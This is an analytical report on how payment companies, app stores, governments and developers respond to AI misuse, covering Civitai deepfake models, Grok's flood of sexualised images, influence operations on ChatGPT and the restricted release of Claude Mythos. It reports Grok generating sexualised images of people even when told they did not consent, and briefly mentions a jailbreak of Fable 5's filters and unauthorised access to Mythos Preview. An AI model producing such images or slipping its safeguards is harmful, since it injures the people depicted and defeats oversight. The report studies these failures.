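Payment companies had their clearest effect on Civitai, an American site where people share image models and add-on files. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable real people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. Another count that year found 33,804 such models. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people but allowed models of them, which could be used to make such images.

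A January 2026 study of Civitai's marketplace shows how the site applied that rule. Users could post a "bounty", a small reward for whoever made the model they wanted. Researchers at Stanford and Indiana University examined the bounties from mid-2023 to the end of 2024 and found that about 90% of deepfake requests were for images of women. Civitai's software labelled deepfake requests automatically, so the site could find them, but it mostly waited for the people depicted to ask for removal, and they might never learn of the requests.

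Payment companies pushed Civitai further. In spring 2025 it tightened its rules on extreme content and told users that card companies were behind the change. In May it banned models of real people altogether. It also cited new laws in the US and Europe, so payment pressure was not the only reason. Its card processor dropped it that month anyway because the site still allowed sexual content in general, and Civitai turned to cryptocurrency.

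The ban was a large concession, but Civitai lost its card processor anyway. Another site in its position might reasonably conclude that there is little point in making concessions. A processor also loses its leverage over a site once it cuts the site off. Civitai kept its ban, but a less scrupulous site that could already support itself with cryptocurrency payments would have nothing more to fear from Visa or Mastercard.

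### Do the stores want to find these apps?

App stores profit from the apps they are supposed to police, which is the most common complaint about them, but the profit is too small to explain much. Thirty per cent of the January apps' $117 million is $35 million. That is the total over the whole life of the apps, split between two of the richest companies in the world, and Apple is unlikely to risk a scandal for its share.

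A better explanation is that the stores lose very little by leaving the apps alone. The woman in a fake picture may own an iPhone, but she won't change phones because doing so would gain her nothing. Testing every image app before and after each update would cost money, and a strict filter would annoy some developers of legitimate editors, who bring in far more revenue than nudify apps do. If this explanation is right, the stores should act quickly when a journalist gives them a list of apps and slowly otherwise, which is roughly what they did.

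Intermediaries also find it easier to drop small developers than large ones. Apple and Google removed dozens of obscure apps in January 2026 but kept Grok and X, and the card companies that had pressured Civitai said nothing publicly about Grok.

### Where the tools go after a ban

When one site bans a tool, people may get it elsewhere. After Civitai's ban, users re-uploaded some of the models to Hugging Face, a much larger host of all sorts of AI models. The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that more than 5,000 of them were there. Hugging Face bans sexual deepfakes made without explicit consent, and it removed some pages promoting nudify services after a reporter asked about them, though WIRED could not establish that the questions prompted the removals.

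Five thousand is about one in seven of the models that the Oxford researchers had counted. The rest are unaccounted for, though some are probably on smaller sites or in private chat groups. A model of a particular woman would still have been harder to find in late 2025 than early that year, but a determined person could train a new one on her photographs.

Displacement probably matters less for apps. Daffalla and colleagues worry mainly about abusers who can use an app but couldn't set up a model themselves, and many of the incidents in schools seem to involve teenagers like this. Moving from the app store to an unfamiliar website is a real but modest obstacle for them. The network that AI Forensics found was registering about 30 new app websites a week at one point, so websites are easy to find. But its operators still went to great trouble to get their apps into the stores, which they probably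 wouldn't have done if websites had worked as well for them.

Some apps also became harder to misuse without being removed. DreamFace and RemakeFace produced nudes in January but nothing more revealing than a bikini in April. The Polish developer of a dress-up app with over 10 million downloads strengthened its Android filter on January 23, within days of the test. The developers of these hosted services want to stay in the store, and fixing an app leaves fewer people looking for a replacement than removing it does.

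### Lawful material

The strongest argument against relying on payment companies is that they remove too much. In July 2025 Itch.io, a site where independent developers sell video games, hid all its adult games from search and browsing. An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, had urged payment companies to stop serving sites that sold games depicting rape and incest. Itch.io said its payment partners were reviewing it and it had no time to sort the games one by one. As a result, lawful games disappeared along with the ones the campaigners had objected to. Itch.io later restored the free adult games. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, which may be accurate, since a payment processor can enforce a card network's rules without the network looking at the product.

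The games involved no AI misuse and, in most cases, no real person, but the mechanism was the same as with Civitai. A card network sets a broad rule to protect its reputation, a processor applies it cautiously, and the site removes whole categories to keep its account. None of these companies has much reason to defend a lawful product that earns it almost nothing. The people who lose income have no one to appeal to, because a private company that declines their business owes them no hearing.

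Civitai's narrow ban on models of real people covered the files that could be used against real women and left drawings of invented characters alone. The payment processor's objection to sexual content covered both. But a narrow rule requires someone to check what each file or app can do, as Daffalla and colleagues did with their pairs of pictures. App stores already employ reviewers who could run that test. Payment companies see only a merchant and a category of goods, so they will probably keep dropping the whole category.

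## Whether a response comes in time

When an app store or a payment company cuts off a harmful product, it prevents only the harm still to come. How much harm it prevents depends on how long people were exposed to the product before then.

The window has three parts. Time to notice (N) runs from the release of a harmful capability until somebody who could act learns of the misuse. Time to decide (D) runs until the developer settles on a remedy, and time to fix (F) until the remedy works. If misuse does h units of harm per day, the total is roughly

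H = h × (N + D + F) + S

where S is the harm that the fix doesn't undo, such as the damage from pictures that people have already saved.

Commercial pressure mostly shortens the time a developer takes to decide on a response. Customers and partners can't object to misuse they haven't noticed, so how quickly it is detected depends on victims, journalists and the developer's own monitoring. How quickly the developer can then fix the problem depends mainly on whether it hosts the model. OpenAI hosted GPT-4o and restored the older version in about a day.

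### Counting Grok's images

Grok answers requests in public on X, the social network that xAI owns. In late 2025 a user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Elon Musk announced a new image-editing feature on December 24, according to the timeline in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Dupré, 2026). Requests to undress women and girls rose sharply between December 28 and 31.

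The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. With help from AI, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up, that is about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, so each day's delay in responding meant an estimated 270,000 more.

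By January, a day's delay probably did more harm than this average suggests. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. If this total is comparable with the Center's, only about 200,000 of the Center's images date from December 29 and 30, and Grok posted nearly 490,000 a day after that. At the Center's rate of 65% sexualised images, that is about 320,000 sexualised images a day.

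The Center's definition of "sexualised" includes anyone in underwear or swimwear. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images in just 11 days* explains that the Center did not examine the original photographs or the requests, so it could not tell whether Grok had edited a real picture or invented one, whether the original picture was already revealing, or whether the person had consented. An image that a woman requested of herself in a swimsuit counts the same as one in which a stranger had Grok undress her. The 3 million is therefore not an estimate of how many people Grok's users abused.

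Chance error in the sample matters much less. It is under one percentage point for the 65% figure. The estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less certain because it rests on only 101 sampled images, and chance alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000.

Other counts of images of women came out very close to the Center's, which is evidence against the suspicion one might have that it counted generously because Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and put the share showing sexualised women at no less than 41%. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, which gives 43%.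 The Center's figure of just under 2 million images of women is about the same share. Much of the gap between the newspaper's 1.8 million and the Center's 3 million seems to arise because the newspaper counted only women.

None of these counts measured consent. Indicator reports that on December 31 Copyleaks, which detects AI-generated material, conservatively estimated a rate of roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image per minute. That estimate covered only the part of the stream Copyleaks was watching. The true rate must be between that and 190 a minute. If only one in ten of the Center's images was abusive, each day of delay still added about 27,000 abusive images.

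The number of images is also an imperfect measure of harm. The hundredth picture of the same woman may hurt her less than the first, while one picture that reaches her employer may be worse than all the others. The counts also leave out everything users made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

### Two weeks to decide

| Date | X and xAI | Investors, partners and campaigners | Governments |
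|---|---|---|---|
| January 2 | Musk laughs at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini | | French ministers report Grok's output to prosecutors; India gives X 72 hours to explain itself |
| January 3 | Musk says people who make illegal content with Grok will face consequences | | Malaysia announces an investigation |
| January 5 | | | Ofcom contacts X; the European Commission calls the images illegal |
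| January 6 | X's head of product announces record engagement | xAI announces $20 billion in new funding | |
| January 8–9 | X limits image requests to Grok's account to paying users | | Britain's prime minister says all options are open; Japan asks X for improvements |
| January 10–11 | | | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| January 12 | | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| January 14 | X stops Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothes | 28 campaign groups ask Apple and Google to drop Grok and X | California opens an investigation |
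| Date unknown | | Apple rejects updates to Grok's app and threatens to remove it | |

The misuse took very little time to notice. People had been getting Grok to undress women in pictures since at least May 2025, so the misuse was foreseeable before the new feature existed. By December 31 it was public knowledge, and Musk was joining in the craze himself.

D took up most of the window. The limit to paying users came eight or nine days after December 31, and the wider block came after 14 days. Engineering seems unlikely to have caused the delay, since a company can restrict a hosted model when something goes wrong. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the example of Google, which paused Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024 when they turned out to be faulty.

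France and India had both complained by the end of January 2. If X had paused Grok's pictures of people then, it would have prevented six days of images, up to January 8. That is 1.2 million images at the newspaper's rate of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, or 1.9 million at the higher rate worked out from the Center's 65%. By either estimate, well over half of the images came after the two governments had complained.

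The publicity that drew attention to the problem probably also made it worse. Musk's picture showed millions of users what the feature could do, and news reports must have reached more. So h was highest while X was deciding what to do, and a quick decision was worth more than the average rate suggests.

### What the fixes left open

Conger and colleagues report that the limit to paying users sharply cut the number of images on X. Henry Ajder, a British specialist in deepfakes, told Fortune that people can easily give false information or use temporary payment methods, which weakens any argument X could make that subscribers are easier to identify from their payment details. The limit also made undressing strangers in pictures something close to a subscription benefit, because Grok told people who hadn't paid that they could subscribe to unlock the feature. Anyone could still edit pictures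 without paying through other parts of X and through Grok's own app and website.

The block on January 14 applied to everyone, including subscribers, but only to Grok's account on X. 9to5Mac's *As pressure mounts for Apple to pull the X app* reports that X separately stopped users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear on the network in places where such pictures are illegal. For some time afterwards, Grok's account mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

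Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine journalists then tried Grok's chatbot on photographs of themselves. In the first round, which dev.ua dates to January 14–16, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those, the reporter had said that the person in the photograph was vulnerable or would be humiliated. According to the security company Malwarebytes, a second round several days later produced them for 29 of 43 requests, even though the reporters had said the subjects did not consent. The share of requests that produced sexualised pictures fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the fall could be chance.

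Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests, so a person whom Grok turned away could not simply have switched to one of them. A thorough fix would therefore have stopped a good deal of this misuse. Specialist sites operated on a far smaller scale. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

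The flood of nonconsensual sexualised images made with Grok was over by April, but NBC News still found dozens made in the previous month. Users had switched to depicting people in towels, sports bras and skintight superhero costumes. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reports that in June Canada's privacy commissioner ruled that the images had broken the country's privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough. The exposure window lasted a little over two weeks for Grok's account on X, but it has no clear end date for the app and website.

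S was also substantial. On January 15, 29% of the images were still on X. That percentage seems to refer to the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample, which X had strong reason to delete first. Nobody knows how many people had saved copies.

### Which pressure worked?

Most of the parties that could have put commercial pressure on xAI apparently didn't. On January 6, X's head of product wrote that engagement over four days had been the highest in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and other news may have contributed, but X's managers were certainly not seeing users leave in large numbers over them.

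xAI announced its $20 billion funding round the same day. Investors had presumably agreed the terms before the scandal, so the round doesn't prove that they approved of what Grok was doing. But when The Atlantic asked X's investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and BlackRock, whether they endorsed this use of Grok, none replied, according to Dupré. An investor who was pressing Musk in private might also have kept quiet, of course.

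From January 9, people needed a subscription to alter pictures through Grok's account. The card networks were handling payments for those subscriptions, which made their public silence harder to excuse.

Apple told US senators in a letter that it had contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, and had required a plan for better moderation. It rejected a first update to the Grok app as insufficient. It then accepted a revised version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app from the App Store. It approved a later version of Grok after more changes. The letter became public only in April, through NBC News, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*.

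This is the best evidence in the affair for market feedback, because a company that xAI needed made a specific demand and xAI changed its product. But the published accounts don't date the rejections, so they might have come before or after X's announcements. Apple also had a reason to play up its role, because it was explaining to politicians why it had left the apps up. And three senators had asked it to remove the apps, so it may have acted partly for political reasons.

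Government pressure is at least as likely as market pressure to have prompted X's restrictions. By January 14, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened an investigation that could end in a large fine, and the British government had threatened to ban X. The Philippines blocked Grok on January 16 and lifted the block five days later, after xAI committed to removing certain tools. X also blocked some pictures only where they were illegal. Apple's rules are the same in every country, so that measure must have been a response to the law.

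Separating the effects of the two pressures would take a similar product that faced only one of them, or at least a dated record of what xAI's managers discussed, and neither seems to be available. It may be that Apple's pressure led to the changes in the app and government pressure led to the changes in the account on X, or that either alone would have been enough. Musk might even have acted without any pressure, though little in his conduct during the first week suggests it.

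### How often companies withdraw anything

Few misuse scandals get as much attention as Grok's. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public, volunteer-run database of AI controversies. They read 200 incidents to draw up a list of possible responses, then had a language model check every incident for each response.

| Response | Incidents | Share |
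|---|---|---|
| A public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% |
| A change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Permanent or long-term withdrawal of a product, feature or dataset | 47 | 4% |

AI companies were involved in 489 of the statements, which ranged from apologies to denials, and in 39 of the withdrawals. At most about 26% of incidents led to a removal, a redesign or a withdrawal, and the share is lower if some incidents appear in more than one row. Public outcry figured in 95 incidents, or 9%, so most companies did not face a reaction like the one to Grok.

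The 4% is not the chance that a developer will withdraw a feature once people are seriously misusing it. The database includes car crashes and police use of face recognition, where withdrawal may not be the obvious remedy, and frauds in which nobody has identified the tool. It also relies on news reports, which miss unannounced fixes. The language model matched human coders' judgments on responses 87% of the time, which is good enough for common responses but could still allow a large error in the figure for one this rare.

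Companies seem more willing to withdraw chatbots that embarrass them. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of publicly reported failures of language-model applications, found severe consequences in about 20% of the incidents that damaged the reputation of the company using the system. Often the company took the system offline, as the parcel firm DPD did with its customer-service chatbot. The two collections are too different for an exact comparison, but the higher figure fits the research on banks and polluters, because customers could see these faults.

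Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied when companies respond at all, using another collection, the AI Incident Database. In 2023 its editors began to tag official responses by the companies that had built or used the AI. Out of 962 incidents, 48 had a tagged response, but when the researchers read the reports, they found only five official statements that the company had volunteered. The others included quotes that journalists had extracted and reactions from victims and politicians. The five included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016, and Google's statement about the Gemini pictures, which had included racially diverse Nazis. In these cases the companies could hardly deny what had happened, and they still said little about what they would do differently.

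Richards and colleagues found that incidents were less likely to draw a response when it was clear who was responsible. The same organisation had both built and used the AI in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the AI made up 9% of the database but 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the people responding were not developers. After pupils at a New Jersey high school passed around fake nudes of their classmates, the response came from parents, the school, the police and legislators. Public outcry over misuse may therefore put no pressure on the company whose tool made it possible.

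A company's response may also depend on the victim's status. When Microsoft's AI harmed an organisation, the company opened an inquiry within a month, but it responded to the people Tay insulted with a blog post. This evidence comes from a handful of cases, and Richards and colleagues call it tentative. Companies that did more than make a statement often did so because lawmakers or regulators could use an existing law.

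### Recalling an open-weight model

If a developer takes a day longer to respond to misuse of a hosted model, the misuse can continue for another day. Delay can do more lasting harm with an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies, and anyone who downloads the model during the delay can misuse it for years.

Suppose an open model is downloaded 100,000 times a day, about the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and one download in 10,000 goes to someone who uses the model to defraud one person a month. After 30 days there are 300 fraudsters. If the developer delists the model then, and nobody can find it elsewhere, the 300 still defraud 3,600 people over the next year. Delisting it ten days earlier would have spared 1,200 of them. If the model had been hosted, the developer could have shut out all the fraudsters at once on either date.

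The invented numbers make delisting look more effective than it is. Copies turn up elsewhere, as happened after Civitai banned models of real people, and determined misusers are likely to be among the first to download a new tool. On the other hand, many downloads are automatic or repeated, so 100,000 downloads means far fewer than 100,000 people.

Companies that rent out computing power could do some of what the developer can't. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes that they suspend access to hardware in an emergency where an AI system is spreading beyond anyone's control. In principle they could also cut off a criminal who runs a large open model on rented machines, but they would first have to know what he was using them for. Cutting off access wouldn't stop people from making fake nudes, because the small image models they use run on a home computer.

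Old models fall out of use as better ones appear, which may eventually reduce the harm. This helps least with tasks that an old model already does well enough, such as making fake nude images from photographs of colleagues.

Market feedback on an open model can influence the developer's next release, but not the one that caused the complaints. The developer therefore has to notice the risk of misuse before release, when there are no victims to complain or for reporters to write about.

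### Misuse that nobody sees

Over 18 months, scammers persuaded a French interior decorator that she was in a relationship with Brad Pitt, allegedly with the help of AI-generated pictures. She sent them $850,000. Richards and colleagues include the case among 44 scams, nearly all of which used deepfakes. While such a fraud is succeeding, even the victim doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Customers, app stores and investors therefore have nothing to react to for as long as the criminal can keep up the deception.

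If the criminal uses a hosted model, the provider can still see his requests. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned groups of ChatGPT accounts from Russia and Iran that ran covert influence campaigns. The Iranian operators had invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish articles and write pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. The articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026).

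The operation had therefore been publishing for about 15 months when OpenAI banned its accounts. This is the best available measure of how long detection took, but it is rough, because the operators may not have used ChatGPT for the earliest articles and OpenAI may have watched the accounts for some time before closing them. Even if detection took only half as long, the window would be more than ten times as long as the one for Grok's account on X.

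Harm also accumulated much more slowly. A hundred articles in 15 months is about seven a month, so a month's delay did much less harm here than an hour's delay did with Grok, at least by number of items. Most of the damage was in S, because the articles stayed online until editors took them down. Mediafax's *Dezinformare cu ajutorul ChatGPT* reports that Middle East Monitor, a British publication, ran at least 21 of them under four of the false names and later removed those authors' pages.

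A single success can also matter more than the monthly rate. The Russian operators posed as a regional education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. The Polish press covered one of the events, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed banning Bandera's admirers from the country. OpenAI rated the campaign's impact at five, the second-highest level on the scale and the highest rating it had given since it began publishing such reports, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

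OpenAI learned much of this because the operators were careless. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, describing what they had done and sometimes claiming credit for things they hadn't. A more disciplined group could have written its reports by hand, or with an open-weight model on its own computers, and OpenAI would have seen far less.

Outsiders could have caught some of it. One of the invented journalists, supposedly an American freelancer, had an Instagram account that the platform's transparency page listed as based in Iran. Any editor could have checked this, but the editors had no particular reason to suspect him, and none of them was a customer with any power over OpenAI in the matter.

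Developers largely decide for themselves whether to search for hidden misuse, since no one outside is pressing them to. Their commercial incentives are somewhat against searching. A company that looks for propagandists and reports what it finds gets headlines linking its product to Russian propaganda, which it could avoid by not looking. Customers' wish for privacy is another reason not to search. OpenAI publishes its findings anyway, perhaps to show governments that it can police itself, or because its staff think it is right.

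Even a successful ban may remove only part of an operation. The Russian group's front organisation, a supposed think-tank called the Social Research Center, had hired researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These researchers interviewed regional experts and wrote most of its original material. Closing the ChatGPT accounts took away the tool the operators used for their paperwork, but the researchers could go on writing.

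## When withholding a capability buys time

When a developer withholds a dangerous capability, only people without a substitute have to wait for it. These people may be the volunteers who maintain software rather than the criminals who attack it, so the value of the delay depends on how quickly each group finds a substitute.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey's model compares how long attackers and defenders take to find a substitute while a developer withholds a capability. Each group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's illustration, well-resourced attackers have λ = 0.95, an average wait of about 13 months, and scattered defenders have λ = 0.70, about 17 months. Commey assumed these values because nobody has measured the real ones.

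Access next year counts for less in the model than access today. If ρ is the yearly rate at which the future loses weight, a group's expected time with the capability, discounted in this way, is

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

A rises with λ, so when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders get. At Commey's ρ of 0.35, the attackers' total is about 2.09 years and the defenders' is 1.90, a difference of roughly two months.

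This doesn't mean the developer should publish, because publication helps most the people who would otherwise have waited longest. With the same numbers, attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, and defenders have a 50% chance. For casual misusers, who would never look for a substitute, the chance is still close to 100%, so they gain more from publication than either group.

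Commey therefore compared four policies: keeping the model under the developer's control, a defender-first window followed by publication, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, keeping control was best in 18.3% and the window in 31.3%. The share for control depended most on the amount of casual misuse. It was 2.5% when casual misuse fell in the bottom quarter of its assumed range and 38.2% when it fell in the top quarter. It depended less on how quickly attackers found substitutes, and was 25.3% when they were slow and 12.9% when they were fast. These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Commey chose. With wider ranges, control was best in 32.3% of combinations.

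### The race inside a defender-first window

A defender-first window gives chosen defenders a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the capability to everyone. If the waiting times are random in the way described above, the probability of this is

P = [μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

where

- μ is the rate per year at which the chosen defenders deploy protection, so that they take 1/μ years on average;
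- λ is the rate per year at which attackers find a substitute;
- τ is the length of the window in years;
- e is the constant 2.718.

The left bracket is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The right bracket is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose attackers have Commey's λ of 0.95 and defenders take three months on average, so μ = 4. This is the fastest deployment in Commey's range; the baseline μ is 2.5, an average of nearly five months. For a window of 63 days (0.173 years), the bracketed terms are 0.81 and 0.57, so P is about 0.46. For a one-year window, P is about 0.80. A longer window adds almost nothing, because attackers win the race 19% of the time however long the developer waits. Slow defenders gain even less from a long window. With μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, P is about 0.11 for a one-year window and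 for any longer one.

The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- patches that don't work;
- uneven rollout, since it treats all the chosen defenders as a single deployment;
- leaks from the chosen defenders;
- a single event that gives many attackers a substitute on the same day, such as the publication of a strong open-weight model.

The last omission could matter a lot. If everyone knows that rivals are about six months behind, the end of the attackers' wait looks more like a fixed date than an event with a constant yearly chance. A six-month window would then be safe for nearly its whole length, and a seventh month would add no protection.

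*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a different model, a game in which the developer moves first and an attacker and a defender then respond. Its results are more favorable to giving defenders a head start. A defender has to build and test a patch, while an attacker only has to turn a flaw into an exploit. When both get the same AI, the defender's whole process speeds up less because of these extra steps. Giving the defender the model early compensates for this, and the developer chose to do so in 80–95% of simulated cases. The inputs came from language models standing in for a panel of experts, so the percentages deserve little weight, but the argument about extra steps seems sound without them.

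### Claude Mythos from April to October 2026

The best real test is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the April 7 launch, which gave access to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, to the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release this model to the public, but it hoped to release equally capable models once it had filters that blocked their most dangerous answers. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

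On June 9, after 63 days, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explains that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but the system passed Fable 5 users' risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model. Whether the release ended the window therefore depends on how well this filtering kept the stronger model's capabilities from attackers.

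The US government evidently had doubts, and on June 12 it imposed export controls over a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The shutdown that followed also cut off the vetted defenders who were using Mythos 5. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new filter. Mythos 5 came back only for a select group of US organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The intervention therefore narrowed the head start it was presumably meant to protect.

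Members of a Discord group told Bloomberg that they gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7, its first day, when CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, still had none (Tech Brew, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Two weeks later the group was still using the model, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion had affected its own systems. The leak did little known harm, but a foreign intelligence service could have used a similar route and would have kept its access secret.

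From August, customers could also have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the results without using the model themselves (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). This is a sensible answer to the leak, because a customer who sees only the faults in its own software has much less to pass on, accidentally or deliberately.

### How many flaws were fixed

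Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most were in the partners' own software, where outsiders can't check whether they were fixed. The few published examples are encouraging. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

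Open-source software is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a running count. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

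Some maintainers ask for reports without outside review, so the stages overlap. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them and less than 2% of all the possible flaws. The second figure is a poor measure because nobody has checked most of those possible flaws.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a security company that sells vulnerability data, gives a much lower number, 217 fixes, with only 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen (2026), comparing the two sets of figures in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas 629 counts every reported flaw that maintainers have since fixed, even if they never replied. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted 421 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard.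 The larger count therefore rose by 208 in the two months when the ledger's rose by 15, so fixing was slow but had not stopped.

These counts allow a rough estimate of μ, the fixing rate. By May 22 maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If Anthropic sent those reports at an even pace from April 7, μ was about 2.5 a year, the same as Commey's baseline. With λ at 0.95, a 63-day window then has a 0.33 probability of succeeding. The true chance is probably lower for open-source software, because a published fix protects only the people who install it. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (a working attack) for an already public Windows flaw, so anyone slow to update is in danger.

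The main obstacle was the limited time people had. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up, and Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, business customers of another Anthropic tool used a publicly available Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI search for flaws, says projects have fixed 80% of the 120 he reported, and credits the checking he does before sending each report. A head start of a few months may therefore help Mozilla or Microsoft a good deal but do very little for volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle.

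### Was the danger oversold?

Patrick Garrity, who wrote both of VulnCheck's reviews, thinks Anthropic exaggerated. By his count, Anthropic had received credit for 442 of the 93,450 flaws added to the public catalogue in 2026, and attackers had exploited two of them. Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, but where maintainers gave their own ratings, they put only 51.3% that high. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for moving data over the internet, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. He judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be of low severity, according to the VulnCheck review. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the project a fantastic PR move and rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

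The complaint about severity is persuasive. The 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic lists as real include duplicates and bugs that maintainers will never fix, and the reviews cover only about a sixth of all findings. The low number of exploited flaws is much weaker evidence. Maintainers hear about these flaws in private, and attackers can't easily exploit flaws they don't know about, so a successful head start would also keep that number low.

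Much of the disagreement may come from treating finding flaws and exploiting them as one skill. Anthropic conceded in May that publicly available models already find large numbers of flaws. Mythos Preview stood out more for turning flaws into attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tests models on simulated company networks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of the networks in AISI's May tests. Commey allows for this difference, since one tool can substitute for another in finding flaws but not in breaking in. Withholding Mythos probably did little to stop attackers from finding flaws, but it kept the best available help with exploiting them out of most people's hands for a while.

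### How soon others caught up

The time gained was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appeared in April. AISI's main test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the May results, Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that by late July four publicly available closed models had completed it, the strongest in six or seven of ten attempts. Rivals had therefore matched Mythos Preview on this test within three and a half months.

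For an attacker, though, a rival's hosted model is a doubtful substitute. AISI and its US counterpart switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, which ordinary customers can't do. OpenAI, like Anthropic, gives the unrestricted versions only to vetted users. An attacker who hasn't been vetted has to get around the filters or use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, came out in June. It performed like the strongest closed models of four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, and like one from nearly seven months earlier on simulated networks. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open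 models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices.

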